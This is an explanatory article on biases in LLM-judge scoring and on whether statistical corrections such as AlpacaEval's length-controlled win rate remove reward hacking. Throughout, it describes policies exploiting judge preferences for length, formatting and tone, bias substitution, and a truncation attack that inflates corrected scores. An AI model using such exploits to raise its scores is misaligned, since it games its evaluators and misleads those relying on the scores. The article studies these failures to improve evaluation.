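# Does statistical debiasing of automatic judge scores remove reward hacking or only hide it?

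## LLM judges, surface features and what it would mean to remove a bias

An LLM judge is a large language model (the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude) that scores answers or picks the better of two, in place of a human rater. Developers turned to such judges because most chatbot requests, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key that a simple program could check against, and human raters are slow and expensive. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was an early systematic study of the practice. It found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human raters on more than 80% of comparisons, about as often as the humans agreed with each other.

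The same study documented systematic faults in LLM judges. They react to surface features, meaning measurable properties of an answer other than its content, such as length, headers, emoji or tone. Since 2024 several benchmark builders have responded with statistical corrections that leave the judge unchanged and adjust its scores afterwards to cancel the effect of a feature. It is easy to show that such an adjustment makes the scores less sensitive to length, but more difficult to determine whether it makes them harder to cheat or only changes how they can be cheated.

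### How a judge produces a score

In pairwise judging, the judge model receives a prompt with instructions, a user's question and two answers labelled A and B. It usually writes a short explanation and ends with a verdict of A, B or a tie. Some systems skip the explanation and read off the probability that the judge assigns to each verdict. In pointwise judging, the judge grades one answer at a time, for example from 1 to 10. Zheng and colleagues noted that pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models (100 models make 4,950 pairs), while pointwise grades can miss small differences and may drift with a newer version of the judge. Many benchmarks therefore compare every model with one fixed baseline and report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge prefers the model's answer to the baseline's.

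A reward model is a specialized pointwise judge. Its builders take a language model and replace its text output with a single number. They then train it on pairs of answers in which a human or another model has marked the better one, until the better answer tends to get the higher number.

People use these scores to rank models on public leaderboards, select answers, and train models. In best-of-N selection, a system generates N answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Training adjusts a language model over many steps to make high-scoring answers more likely. In both cases, the model is called the policy. The three uses differ in how strongly they optimize for the score. A leaderboard by itself only reports scores, though developers who want to rank higher also optimize for them. Training directly optimizes the model for whatever the score rewards.

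### Which surface features move verdicts

Zheng and colleagues tested whether LLM judges favor longer answers. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding information, and pasted the rephrased copy in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the longer version in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

LLM judges in late 2026 do not consistently favour long answers, although results like these gave rise to that belief. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, padded the better of two answers with redundant sentences. GPT-3.5 Turbo then chose that answer more often, by 9 percentage points. Five judges released in 2026 chose it less often, by 12 points at the median, although the prompt told them to ignore length. Padding arguably does make an answer worse, but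 the study counts the change as a bias because the padded answer was still the better of the two. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no correlation between length difference and verdict in any of 21 judges, on one benchmark with one set of instructions. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, got mixed results from five slightly older models. On pairs where one answer was just a wordier version of the other, Llama 3.3 clearly favoured the longer text and Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter.

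By contrast, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, rewrote answer pairs so that the worse answer was the long one. Judges then changed between 11% and 74% of their originally correct verdicts. These findings conflict less than they seem to. A correlation over naturally occurring answers combines the effect of length on the judge with any difference in quality between long and short answers, while a rewriting test tries to hold quality constant. The judges also differ. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter model trained specifically for judging, changed 74% of its correct verdicts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed 11%.

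Judges also respond to surface features other than length, and at least one now has a larger effect. Soumik gave judges the same content with markdown formatting (headers, bullet points, bold type) and as plain prose. Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time on a subset of 30 pairs; two human annotators chose it 57% of the time. When Lukassen and colleagues had the better answer rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the share of the 2026 judges' verdicts favoring it fell by a median of 68 points, though the rewriting may also have made the answer less clear. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), an LLM judge preferred stories by reasoning models in 59 of 60 pairs, while human readers preferred them 55.2% of the time. The study links part of that gap to surface style.

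Zhou and colleagues use "bias" only for cases where a judge's verdict changes with some irrelevant property while the quality of the answers stays fixed. If a judge misses a wrong square root, that is an error of knowledge or reasoning rather than a bias, and adjusting for length or formatting will not fix it.

### Goodhart's law and reward hacking

In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone uses them for control. Goodhart's law is the popular version of this observation, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For example, British school league tables counted how many GCSEs, the exams pupils take at about 16, were graded C or better. Schools responded by concentrating on pupils at the border between D and C, which raised the count but did nothing for a pupil who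 might have moved from an E to a D.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking in terms of a true objective, which nobody can measure directly, and a proxy for it, such as a judge's score. A model hacks its reward when optimization moves it towards answers that raise the proxy while degrading or bypassing the true objective. The two usually rise together early in training. Under stronger optimization, the model reaches kinds of answers that were rare in the data used to build the proxy, and a superficial correlate of quality can dominate their scores.

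A measurement's bias is separate from the exploitation of that bias. The league table was crude before any school reacted to it. Likewise, a judge can give longer answers higher marks even if nobody has lengthened an answer to raise its score. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, demonstrated this bias in AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions with a GPT-4 judge. The same model won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

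Evidence that a bias was exploited has to come from what developers did next or what happened in training. When Dubois and colleagues corrected the leaderboard for length, the models that fell furthest in rank were open-source models trained on preference feedback. That fits the hypothesis that those models had exploited the bias. It does not prove that their developers intended this, and exploitation doesn't require intent. A developer who trains on a reward model that also favors long answers will get long answers without ever looking at the leaderboard.

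### Log-odds, and what a regression subtracts

Most statistical corrections use logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, here whether the judge prefers a given answer. The method works with log-odds. The odds of winning are the probability of winning divided by the probability of losing, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio:

$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

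A probability of 50% gives odds of 1 to 1 and log-odds of 0. Log-odds of 1 correspond to odds of about 2.72 to 1, which is a probability of 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. Log-odds are useful because contributions can be added without the probability leaving the range from 0 to 100%. The regression fits a coefficient for each feature so that the model reproduces the recorded verdicts as closely as possible.

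In an invented example, a model's log-odds of beating the baseline are 1.0, and the fitted regression attributes 0.2 of that to the model itself and 0.8 to its longer answers. Setting the length term to zero leaves 0.2, which lowers the win probability from 73% to 55%. AlpacaEval uses this type of calculation for its length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would be if both answers were equally long. Another method, stratification, computes scores separately within groups of similar comparisons, such as those where the model's answer is longer, and then averages across the groups. A third method uses a sample of human labels to estimate the judge's error.

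The 0.8 in the example is suspect, however. The regression measures how strongly length was associated with winning, given the other terms, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Length as nuisance, cause and sign

In causal inference, a confounder is a third factor that influences both of the things being compared. Suppose some questions ask for a detailed plan, and one model happens to be good at plans. Those questions lead to both long answers and wins for that model, so length and winning will correlate even if length doesn't affect the judge's verdict. Comparing answers to the same kind of question corrects for this. A mediator lies on the path from cause to effect. If a model writes long answers and the judge scores them higher for being long, length mediates part of the model's effect on the verdict. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator and try to isolate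 the effect that does not pass through it, though they also call it a confounder in places.

Whether one should want to remove a mediator depends on what travels along that path, and with length the answer changes from case to case:

- Length is a nuisance when the extra words are padding. Removing its effect is then exactly right.
- It can be a cause of quality, or at least a condition for it, when the extra words contain the missing step of a proof or the exception that a reader needed to know about.
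- It may also be only a sign of quality. If abler models tend to write more, length predicts quality across models, yet adding words to any particular answer would not improve it. Ability is then a confounder.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the effect of length itself from the effect of the information that longer answers carry. They split an answer's quality into "desirability", which includes qualities such as correctness and consistency, and "information mass", the amount of information it carries. GPT-4, as judge, preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones and ordinary ones to concise ones. But an ordinary answer pasted three times in a row, which added length but no information, lost more often than it won. GPT-4 seems to have favoured longer answers mainly because they carried more information. Soumik's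 results are compatible with this. All five of his judges preferred a complete answer to a cut-off version of it, with 88% to 100% accuracy, including the judges that did not favour wordier text in general.

The first experiment is limited because it used GPT-4's own preferences as the measure of quality. Hu and colleagues also wrote a system prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers, which raised GPT-4's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70%. The win rate alone doesn't show whether the answers improved or only matched GPT-4's preferences more closely.

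A correction that subtracts everything associated with length treats the whole association as bias. If longer answers scored higher because they contained more content, the correction lowers scores they deserved. Length can also be associated with scores because more capable models write longer answers, in which case the regression has to separate the effect of ability from the effect of length. This is hard to do when a model nearly always writes more than its opponent, because the data then include few comparisons where its answer isn't the longer one.

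### Three outcomes of a correction

Suppose a developer corrects a reward for length, the target feature, and then trains a policy against the corrected reward. Three results matter most.

The correction may remove the bias. In that case, padding no longer raises the score, the policy stops producing it, no other feature becomes more common in its place, and the answers improve.

A correction can also move the bias to another feature. Surface features are linked, so changing one can change others. For example, caveats take up words, so a policy under pressure to write less may drop them. Its answers then sound more confident, and if the reward also favours a confident tone, the policy can score higher without being right more often. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, call this bias substitution and formally define it along with the other outcomes. Bias substitution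 occurs when optimisation pressure shifts to an off-target feature, meaning any surface feature the correction did not aim at, and true quality does not rise.

Finally, the correction may remove real quality along with the bias, which is overcorrection. The policy leaves out the padding and the missing step too, and no other surface feature need change. (Mixed results occur as well. Quality can rise while some other feature inflates a little.)

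All of these can look alike on the data that benchmark builders usually check. Builders estimate a correction on audit data, a fixed set of existing answers, and then confirm on those or similar answers that the score no longer follows length. A regression passes this check almost automatically, because fitting it removes the relationship between score and length in the audit data. The check provides little evidence about the answers a policy will write once it is optimized for the corrected score.

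Lamparth and colleagues argue for different evidence, starting with optimized outputs, the answers a policy gives after training or selection against the corrected score. A full training run is not always necessary, because best-of-N selection or a short run already applies optimization pressure. Comparing the results with those from the uncorrected score shows what the correction changed. The evaluation also has to measure features of these outputs other than length, and Lamparth and colleagues suggest at least expressed confidence and sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user. Even if these measurements show no bias, it may have moved to a feature that was not measured.

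We still need a check of quality that does not depend on the judge, because a policy that has learned what a judge rewards will score well with that judge whether or not its answers are good. Questions with known answers work well for facts and mathematics. Open-ended writing is usually checked against human preferences, which are less reliable than they may seem. Dubois and colleagues used Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models, but called it only a "silver standard" because voters may themselves go by surface features and overlook whether an answer is true.

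## AlpacaEval: regression on answer length

AlpacaEval began in 2023 as a development tool for Alpaca, an instruction-following model from Stanford. The benchmark's 805 instructions come from five existing collections and are mostly simple requests in English. Version 2.0 uses the November 2023 preview of GPT-4 Turbo as both baseline and judge. The judge receives the two answers in random order and outputs a single token indicating the better one. The software records the probability of that token, so a narrow preference might count as 0.55 rather than 1. It then averages these values over all instructions to get the win rate. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, a run cost less than $10 and took under three minutes.

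AlpacaEval at first made no adjustment for length, because its human annotators also preferred longer answers. That became a problem once developers treated it as a public leaderboard. In March 2024, its win rates ranked three models in an order few users would have chosen. A fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, a small open model, had a win rate of 34.9% with answers averaging 2,616 characters. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's strongest model, had 29.0% with 1,388 characters, and GPT-4 had 23.6% with 1,365.

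### The regression term by term

Dubois and colleagues responded with a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference. Call the evaluated model $m$, the baseline $b$ and the instruction $x$, and let $q$ be the predicted probability that the judge prefers the evaluated model's answer. The log-odds are the sum of a model term, a length term and an instruction term:

$$\ln\frac{q}{1-q} = M + L + I$$

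The model term, $M=\theta_m-\theta_b$, is a constant for each model. It captures whatever, other than length, generally influences the judge across that model's answers.

The length term is $L=\phi_{m,b}\tanh(d/s)$, where $d$ is the length of the evaluated model's answer minus that of the baseline's, and $s$ is the standard deviation of such differences. The coefficient $\phi_{m,b}$ measures how strongly length is associated with winning for this particular model. The formula does not subtract the average difference, so the term is zero when the two answers are equally long. The tanh function makes each further increase in the difference count for less. A difference of one standard deviation becomes 0.76, two become 0.96 and three become 0.995.

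In the instruction term, $I=(\psi_m-\psi_b)\gamma_x$, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, which might, for example, be much better at coding than at other tasks. The coefficient $\psi_m$ describes how closely the evaluated model's results follow that difficulty. Dubois and colleagues include the term because it explains some of the variation between instructions, which makes the other estimates more precise.

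The fit uses only the judge's recorded preferences, with no human labels. Dubois and colleagues first estimate the difficulty of each instruction with a joint regression over all models, fixing $\psi_m-\psi_b$ at one. They then keep those values and fit $\theta$, $\phi$ and $\psi$ for each model separately, so that adding a model to the leaderboard does not change the other models' scores. A leaderboard of 120 models needs 1,165 parameters, estimated from 96,600 judgments. The procedure also penalizes large coefficients. The penalty on $\phi$ is meant to weaken an attack in which a developer cuts a model's weak answers short.

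To get the length-controlled win rate, one sets the length difference to zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the whole length term drops out. The other two terms give a probability for each instruction, and the corrected score is the average over all $N$ instructions, as a percentage:

$$\frac{100}{N}\sum_{x}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(M+I)}}$$

The regression adjusts the overall score without changing any of the judge's individual verdicts. The adjusted score still behaves like a win rate, in that a model scores 50% against itself and swapping model and baseline turns 40% into 60%.

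### What the corrected number estimates

In causal inference, this is an estimate of a controlled direct effect, which is the effect of changing one thing while holding a mediator at a chosen value. Here, the change is replacing the baseline with the evaluated model, and the mediator is the length difference, held at zero. This interpretation requires three assumptions.

One assumption is that the regression includes every factor that influences both the length of an answer and the verdict on it. This fails if a model writes more on the tasks it is good at, as in the earlier example of detailed plans, and the correction then removes some of the credit the model earned through ability. The instruction term only partly prevents this, because it uses the same difficulty value for every model on a given instruction and cannot represent what a particular model knows.

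The method also needs enough comparisons between answers of nearly equal length, which statisticians call positivity. The baseline's answers average 2,049 characters, while Claude 2's average only 1,069. If few of Claude 2's answers are close to the baseline's length, its corrected score depends heavily on the shape of the tanh curve.

Finally, it has to make sense to compare models as if their answers were equally long, which Dubois and colleagues list among their simplifying assumptions. Some questions deserve a short answer, and nobody observes what a terse model would have written with another thousand characters.

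Even if all three hold, a direct effect includes every influence that does not pass through length, so it includes tone and formatting as well as correctness.

### From padding to tone

A constructed example shows why that matters. Suppose a model's model term is −0.4 and its length term is 0.61, ignoring the instruction term. (A coefficient of 0.8 and an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's would give 0.61.) The log-odds add up to 0.21, a raw win rate of 55%. Removing the length term leaves −0.4, or 40%. The correction has worked as intended, and the model no longer gains from its padding.

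Now the developer trains the model to stop padding and instead sound upbeat and certain, a tone that adds 0.6 to the judge's preference. The answers are as long as the baseline's, so the length term is zero. Nearly every answer has this tone and the regression has no term for it, so its effect is added to the model term, which rises from −0.4 to 0.2. The corrected win rate returns to 55%, although the content is no better than before.

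| | Model term | Length term | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded answers | −0.4 | 0.61 | 55% | 40% |
| No padding, new tone | 0.2 | 0 | 55% | 55% |

The raw win rate has not moved at all. A developer who watches the corrected score sees a gain of 15 points.

An effect of 0.6 would mean winning about 65% of comparisons between otherwise equal answers, which is modest by the standards of 2024 judges. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, took answers with a given stylistic pattern, removed the pattern and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two versions, using 200 pairs per pattern. It preferred the version with an affirmative tone 88.75% of the time, the one with bold type 89.5% and the one with emoji 86.75%. They also found that the top models on AlpacaEval made heavy use of bold type, lists and exclamation marks. These results show that developers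 had an opportunity to exploit style, but establishing that the correction made them switch from padding to tone would require comparing models trained with and without it.

Dubois and colleagues note that the regression could include other features in the same way as length. A tone feature would close this gap if someone thought to add it, could measure it and had answers that varied in tone.

### The verbosity test

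Dubois and colleagues tested whether the correction made the score harder to manipulate by running six models under three prompts. One was the standard prompt, one asked for as much detail as possible, and one asked the model to be concise without losing necessary information. The table gives each model's lowest and highest score across the three prompts.

| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
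|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | 22.9–64.3% | 41.9–51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7–24.6% | 23.0–23.7% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023, "gpt4_0613") | 9.4–23.2% | 21.6–33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2–24.4% | 18.2–30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4–12.8% | 15.8–22.0% |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0–2.9% | 4.5–6.8% |

The paper's summary measure, the standard deviation relative to the mean, fell from 25% to 10%, but the effect was very uneven. After the correction, Mixtral's scores hardly moved, while the spread for gpt4_0613 shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 percentage points. Percentage points are a somewhat unfair measure for scores near zero, which have little room to move. In log-odds, the correction removed about 42% of the spread for gpt4_0613 and 78% for GPT-4 Turbo. The remaining spread was still large enough to affect rankings. When told to be detailed, Claude 2.1 scored 30.3%, about the same as gpt4_0613 with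 the standard prompt (30.2%).

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reached a similar result by a different method, using a version of Llama 3 8B trained to obey length limits. Changing only the requested length moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%, so a developer could search for the most favourable length.

Not all of the remaining spread is bias. Some readers are better served by a detailed answer, and a perfect metric would then also score it higher. Hu and colleagues collected human votes that help separate this benefit from bias. People compared GPT-4 Turbo's answers under several prompts, first with the usual baseline answers and then with baseline answers that GPT-4 had written to fit the same range of word counts.

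| Prompt | Human votes, usual baseline | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Human votes, baseline of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% | 58.9% |

Hu and colleagues concluded that adjusting for length afterwards is unreliable, because the length-controlled win rate missed the votes against the usual baseline by as much as 24 points, while the raw win rate missed them by at most about 5. But the length-controlled win rate is meant to estimate who would win at equal length, which the votes in the last column measure more directly. It was closer to those votes than the raw win rate was for all three prompts.

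However, people preferred the detailed, relevant and logical answers 58.9% of the time when the competing answer was similarly long, while the corrected score of 49.4% showed no improvement over GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers. If the votes are a fair measure of quality, the regression removed a real gain along with the effect of length. This evidence of overcorrection comes from a single model and a single prompt.

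### Who rose and who fell

On the March 2024 leaderboard, the correction mostly helped proprietary models, which wrote shorter answers. The model gpt4_0613 rose 20 places as its score went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Mistral Large rose 10 places, Claude 2 rose 9, and Claude 3 Opus rose 5. Three open models near the top each fell 8 places. One of them, the Mistral 7B variant with the 2,616-character answers, dropped from 34.9% to 30.0%. Its developer, Snorkel, had trained it on the choices of a small ranking model called PairRM and then submitted the best of 16 answers to each instruction.

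These falls led Dubois and colleagues to hypothesize that open models had exploited the length bias. However, rank is a rough guide because scores at the bottom of the table are close together. Guanaco 13B fell 12 places when its score changed by half a percentage point. Its developers had trained it on example answers, without any preference training.

Hu and colleagues made a more informative comparison by testing the open TÜLU 2 models before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO made the answers 39% to 45% longer. It also raised the largest model's win rate by 8.3 points against the usual baseline and by 7.0 points against baseline answers of similar length. For the smallest model, the gains were 4.7 and 3.2 points. So length inflated the measured improvement, but between two thirds and five sixths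 of it remained when the competing answers were about as long. The remaining gain may still come partly from other features that raise the judge's scores, such as formatting.

### What agreement with Chatbot Arena shows

The main argument for the correction was that it brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Across 38 models, the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they match exactly, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. A bootstrap test, which repeats the calculation on random resamples of the data, gave a p-value of 0.07 for the difference. This is suggestive but above the customary threshold of 0.05.

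The high figure also depends on which models one includes, since almost any benchmark can tell a very weak model from a very strong one. LMSYS's *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), from the group that ran Chatbot Arena, restricted the comparison to 20 leading models and got 0.908 for the length-controlled win rate. MT-Bench, an older benchmark, got 0.913 on the same models but could confidently separate only 22.6% of the pairs, against 83.2% for AlpacaEval. LMSYS therefore warned against relying on Spearman correlations. (The group was introducing a competing benchmark, which came out ahead on its measures.)

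A harder problem is that human voters favour long answers too. Zhang and colleagues counted words in about 50,000 Arena votes. Preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160, a difference of 20%. In AlpacaEval's own judgments the averages were 325 and 239, a difference of 36%. AlpacaEval's paid annotators, a separate group, showed the same tendency. A rule that always picks the longer answer agreed with their majority 62.2% of the time, nearly as often as an individual annotator did (65.7%).

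The improved correlation is still informative despite these figures. If voters had rewarded length as strongly as the judge did, removing the effect of length from the judge's scores should have made the two rankings less alike. They became more alike, which suggests that length affected the raw leaderboard more than it affected voters' choices. The improvement is little help in judging whether either ranking tracks quality. Voters' preference for length presumably reflects useful content only in part.

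Agreement with voters is also a poor way to detect biases that voters share. According to Zhang and colleagues, both GPT-4 and people preferred bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, while only GPT-4 also preferred emoji and links. A model that switched from padding to an affirmative tone could therefore rise on both leaderboards, and the correlation between them would stay high. More recent voters have similar tastes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French voting site compar:IA, found that bold type had the strongest association with votes of any formatting feature, and that adjusting for style significantly changed the ratings of 87 of the 116 models.

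Dubois and colleagues computed the 0.98 correlation on models built before the length-controlled win rate existed. The correlation therefore measures how well the corrected score ranks models tuned, if at all, to the old score. Once the corrected score became the default, developers had a reason to optimize for it. The 0.98 does not measure how well the score ranks models optimized in that way.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

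Researchers still use the length-controlled win rate, mainly in papers on preference training. *SP^2DPO* (January 2026) reports it beside the raw win rate and follows the official procedure. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the three-term regression to a different task, judging how well answers suit a particular user.

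Many papers go further and use the length-controlled win rate to test for length exploitation. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) presents a method with the best length-controlled win rate, though not the best raw one, and concludes that the method's gains do not come from verbosity. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) makes a similar argument using the length-controlled win rate and a style-controlled score from another benchmark. *AdaDPO* (2026) compares a variant of DPO with the original under 16 training configurations. The variant had the higher length-controlled win rate in 13 configurations but the higher raw win rate in only 9. The gap between corrected and raw scores favoured the variant in 14, which the paper interprets as reduced length exploitation.

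That gap is weak evidence for the claim. When longer answers tend to win, the formula raises the scores of models that write less than the baseline and lowers the scores of those that write more. A larger gap in the model's favour therefore mostly reflects shorter answers or a different length coefficient. The gap would look the same if the model had replaced padding with a persuasive tone.

Others regard the length correction as a penalty that can lower a model's score unfairly. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports a surprisingly low score for a model trained on GPT-4o's preferences, and suggests this is likely because its answers were about 200 characters longer than the comparison model's.

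For strong recent models, the ranking can depend on how length is corrected for. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, ran AlpacaEval's instructions with three newer judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On raw win rates, all three placed Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, above Claude Opus 4.5, whose answers were 43% shorter. Ayyagari then adjusted for length, first by keeping only comparisons of similar length and then, separately, by fitting a logistic regression for each model. After adjustment, the order of these two models depended on the judge and the method. Under both adjustments, Qwen3-Next-80B still beat the larger Qwen3-235B with every judge, even though it wrote longer answers. Depending on the judge, two to four of the nine pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were statistically indistinguishable.

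The official leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a software vendor's glossary page. OpenAI no longer offers the original judge, the GPT-4 Turbo preview. Its *Deprecations* page lists the model under two shutdown dates, 26 March and 23 October 2026, both now past. The baseline's answers are still available, but scoring a new model now requires using another judge, whose length bias may differ, and refitting the regression to its judgments.

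## AlpacaEval under truncation: regression, stratification and normalization compared

Regression was one of several length corrections proposed for AlpacaEval in early 2024. Users of the benchmark had suggested two simpler ones online, and Dubois and colleagues tested both against their own regression method.

The length-balanced win rate stratifies comparisons into two groups, those where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and those where it is shorter, and gives both groups equal weight. A model therefore can't raise its score by writing the longer answer more often if its win rate within each group stays the same.

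The length-normalized win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average length difference between the two models' answers. Dubois and colleagues tried several functions and got the best results from a logistic one, an S-shaped curve that levels off for large differences. The result is no longer a true win rate because it can exceed 100%. If the divisor for a terse model were 0.8, a raw win rate of 90% would become 112.5%.

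### Why thin strata are fragile

In an invented example, a model writes the longer answer on 780 of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and wins 390 of those comparisons (50%). It writes the shorter answer on the other 25 and wins 15 (60%). Its raw win rate is 405 out of 805, or 50.3%. Its balanced win rate, the average of 50% and 60%, is 55%.

If the judge reversed its verdict on five of the 25 short answers, the raw rate would move by 0.6 points and the balanced rate by 10, because the balanced rate counts each verdict in the small group about 31 times as much as one in the large group. Even without manipulation, the balanced rate has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 5 points, compared with 1.8 for the raw rate. The models that most need a length correction are those that nearly always write more than the baseline, or nearly always less, and these models also have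 a stratum with few answers.

### The truncation test

A developer can exploit this weighting. Dubois and colleagues truncated GPT-4's answers to a few characters each, except those that were much better than the baseline's answer and about as long. The resulting set had a raw win rate of 3.7% but a length-balanced win rate of 44.5%, not far below the 50% that the baseline scores against itself.

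To see how this can happen, suppose 25 answers stay intact, are slightly longer than the baseline's, and win 22 times, while the 780 truncated answers win 8 times. The raw win rate is 30 out of 805, or 3.7%. The balanced rate is the average of 88% and 1%, or 44.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the 25 intact answers.

The regression is vulnerable for a different reason. Recall that it adds a model term $M$, a length term and an instruction term. Leave out the instruction term, and let the length term be about 0 for intact answers and $-\phi$ for stumps, where $\phi$ is the length coefficient. The best fit to the same counts is then

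$$M=\ln\frac{22}{3}=1.99,\qquad M-\phi=\ln\frac{8}{772}=-4.57,$$

so $\phi$ is 6.56. The regression attributes the stumps' losses entirely to their length. Setting the length difference to zero removes that handicap, and the formula predicts that all 780 answers would have won 88% of the time at full length. But the attacker cut those answers because they were weak. Quality determined length, which makes it a confounder that the regression doesn't include.

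In the actual test, the unpenalized regression gave 25.9%. This is less extreme than the result in the sketch, probably because real lengths are less clearly separated and the instruction term accounts for some of the losses.

The regression's penalty on $\phi$ is there to limit this attack. It grows with the square of $\phi$, so a large length coefficient makes the fit worse and the regression has to explain more of the losses by a lower model term. In the invented example, fixing $\phi$ at smaller values has this effect:

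| Length coefficient $\phi$ | Model term $M$ | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6.56 (no penalty) | 1.99 | 88% |
| 2 | −1.4 | 20% |
| 1 | −2.3 | 9% |
| 0 (no length correction) | −3.25 | 3.7% |

In the test, the penalty reduced the score from 25.9% to 12.2%, while Dubois and colleagues saw almost no effect on ordinary models. A stronger penalty would further reduce the attack's gains but would also weaken the correction for other models. As the penalty grows, the corrected score approaches the raw win rate.

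The regression raised the truncated answers' score from the judge's 3.7% to 25.9%, so the correction itself had become exploitable. The direction of the exploit had also reversed, since the raw score rewards padding and never rewards cutting an answer to a fragment. The test doesn't prove that truncation would have raised a model's corrected score, however. The GPT-4 versions near the top of the March 2024 leaderboard had corrected scores between 30.2% and 50% with their full answers.

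### How the methods compare

Dubois and colleagues compared the methods on three measures. The truncation column shows how many points each correction added to the truncated answers' raw 3.7%, and the regression's figure includes the penalty. Gameability is the relative spread of scores across the three verbosity prompts described earlier.

| Method | Gain from truncation | Gameability | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
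|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Regression (length-controlled) | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |

(The paper gives the raw gameability as 25% in one place and 26% in another.)

The length-balanced win rate does worse than the regression on every measure. Normalization comes closer, and it resists truncation best. Its divisor depends only on how long the answers are, not on which ones lost, so an attacker can't create a false link between shortness and losing. Normalization can only scale the raw score, and here it roughly doubled it, from 3.7% to 7.3%. Dubois and colleagues preferred the regression because it estimates a defined quantity, behaves like a win rate and did slightly better on the other two measures. The correlations are a weak reason to choose between the methods, since even the largest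 gap was not statistically significant.

### Matching lengths before judging

All three corrections use whatever lengths the evaluated model produces, so its developer controls which comparisons count as long or short. Hu and colleagues removed much of that control in AdapAlpaca, the source of the length-matched comparisons in the previous section. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer each of AlpacaEval's 805 instructions five times, within limits of 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words. The judge compares a model's answer with the reference answer from the same range. A truncated answer would gain nothing here, because the judge would compare it with a complete short answer and no later adjustment would make up for the loss.

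Matching also avoids estimating how a model would have done at a length it rarely produced. The five sets of reference answers show how wrong such an estimate can be. Hu and colleagues scored each set against AlpacaEval's usual baseline answers, which average 364 words.

| Requested words | Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–200 | 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
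| 200–400 | 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 400–600 | 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 600–800 | 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 800–1,000 | 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

For the first four sets, the regression works fairly well, shrinking a range of 50 points to about 10. For the longest answers, the raw rate falls by 4 points and the corrected rate by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that excessively long answers become less consistent, which could explain the raw decline. The much larger corrected decline probably comes from the regression. When nearly every answer is far longer than the baseline's, the tanh curve is almost flat, so the length term is nearly constant across instructions. The model term is constant too, so the data hardly determine how much of the effect belongs to each term.

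Comparing answers of similar length also brought the judge's win rates closer to human ones. Hu and colleagues collected human votes on answers by GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B, each under three prompts. With references of similar length, all nine of the judge's win rates were within 1.2 points of the human ones. With the usual baseline, the raw win rates were off by 2.3 to 5.4 points. This suggests that length caused much of the disagreement, although other surface features may still raise both human and judge ratings.

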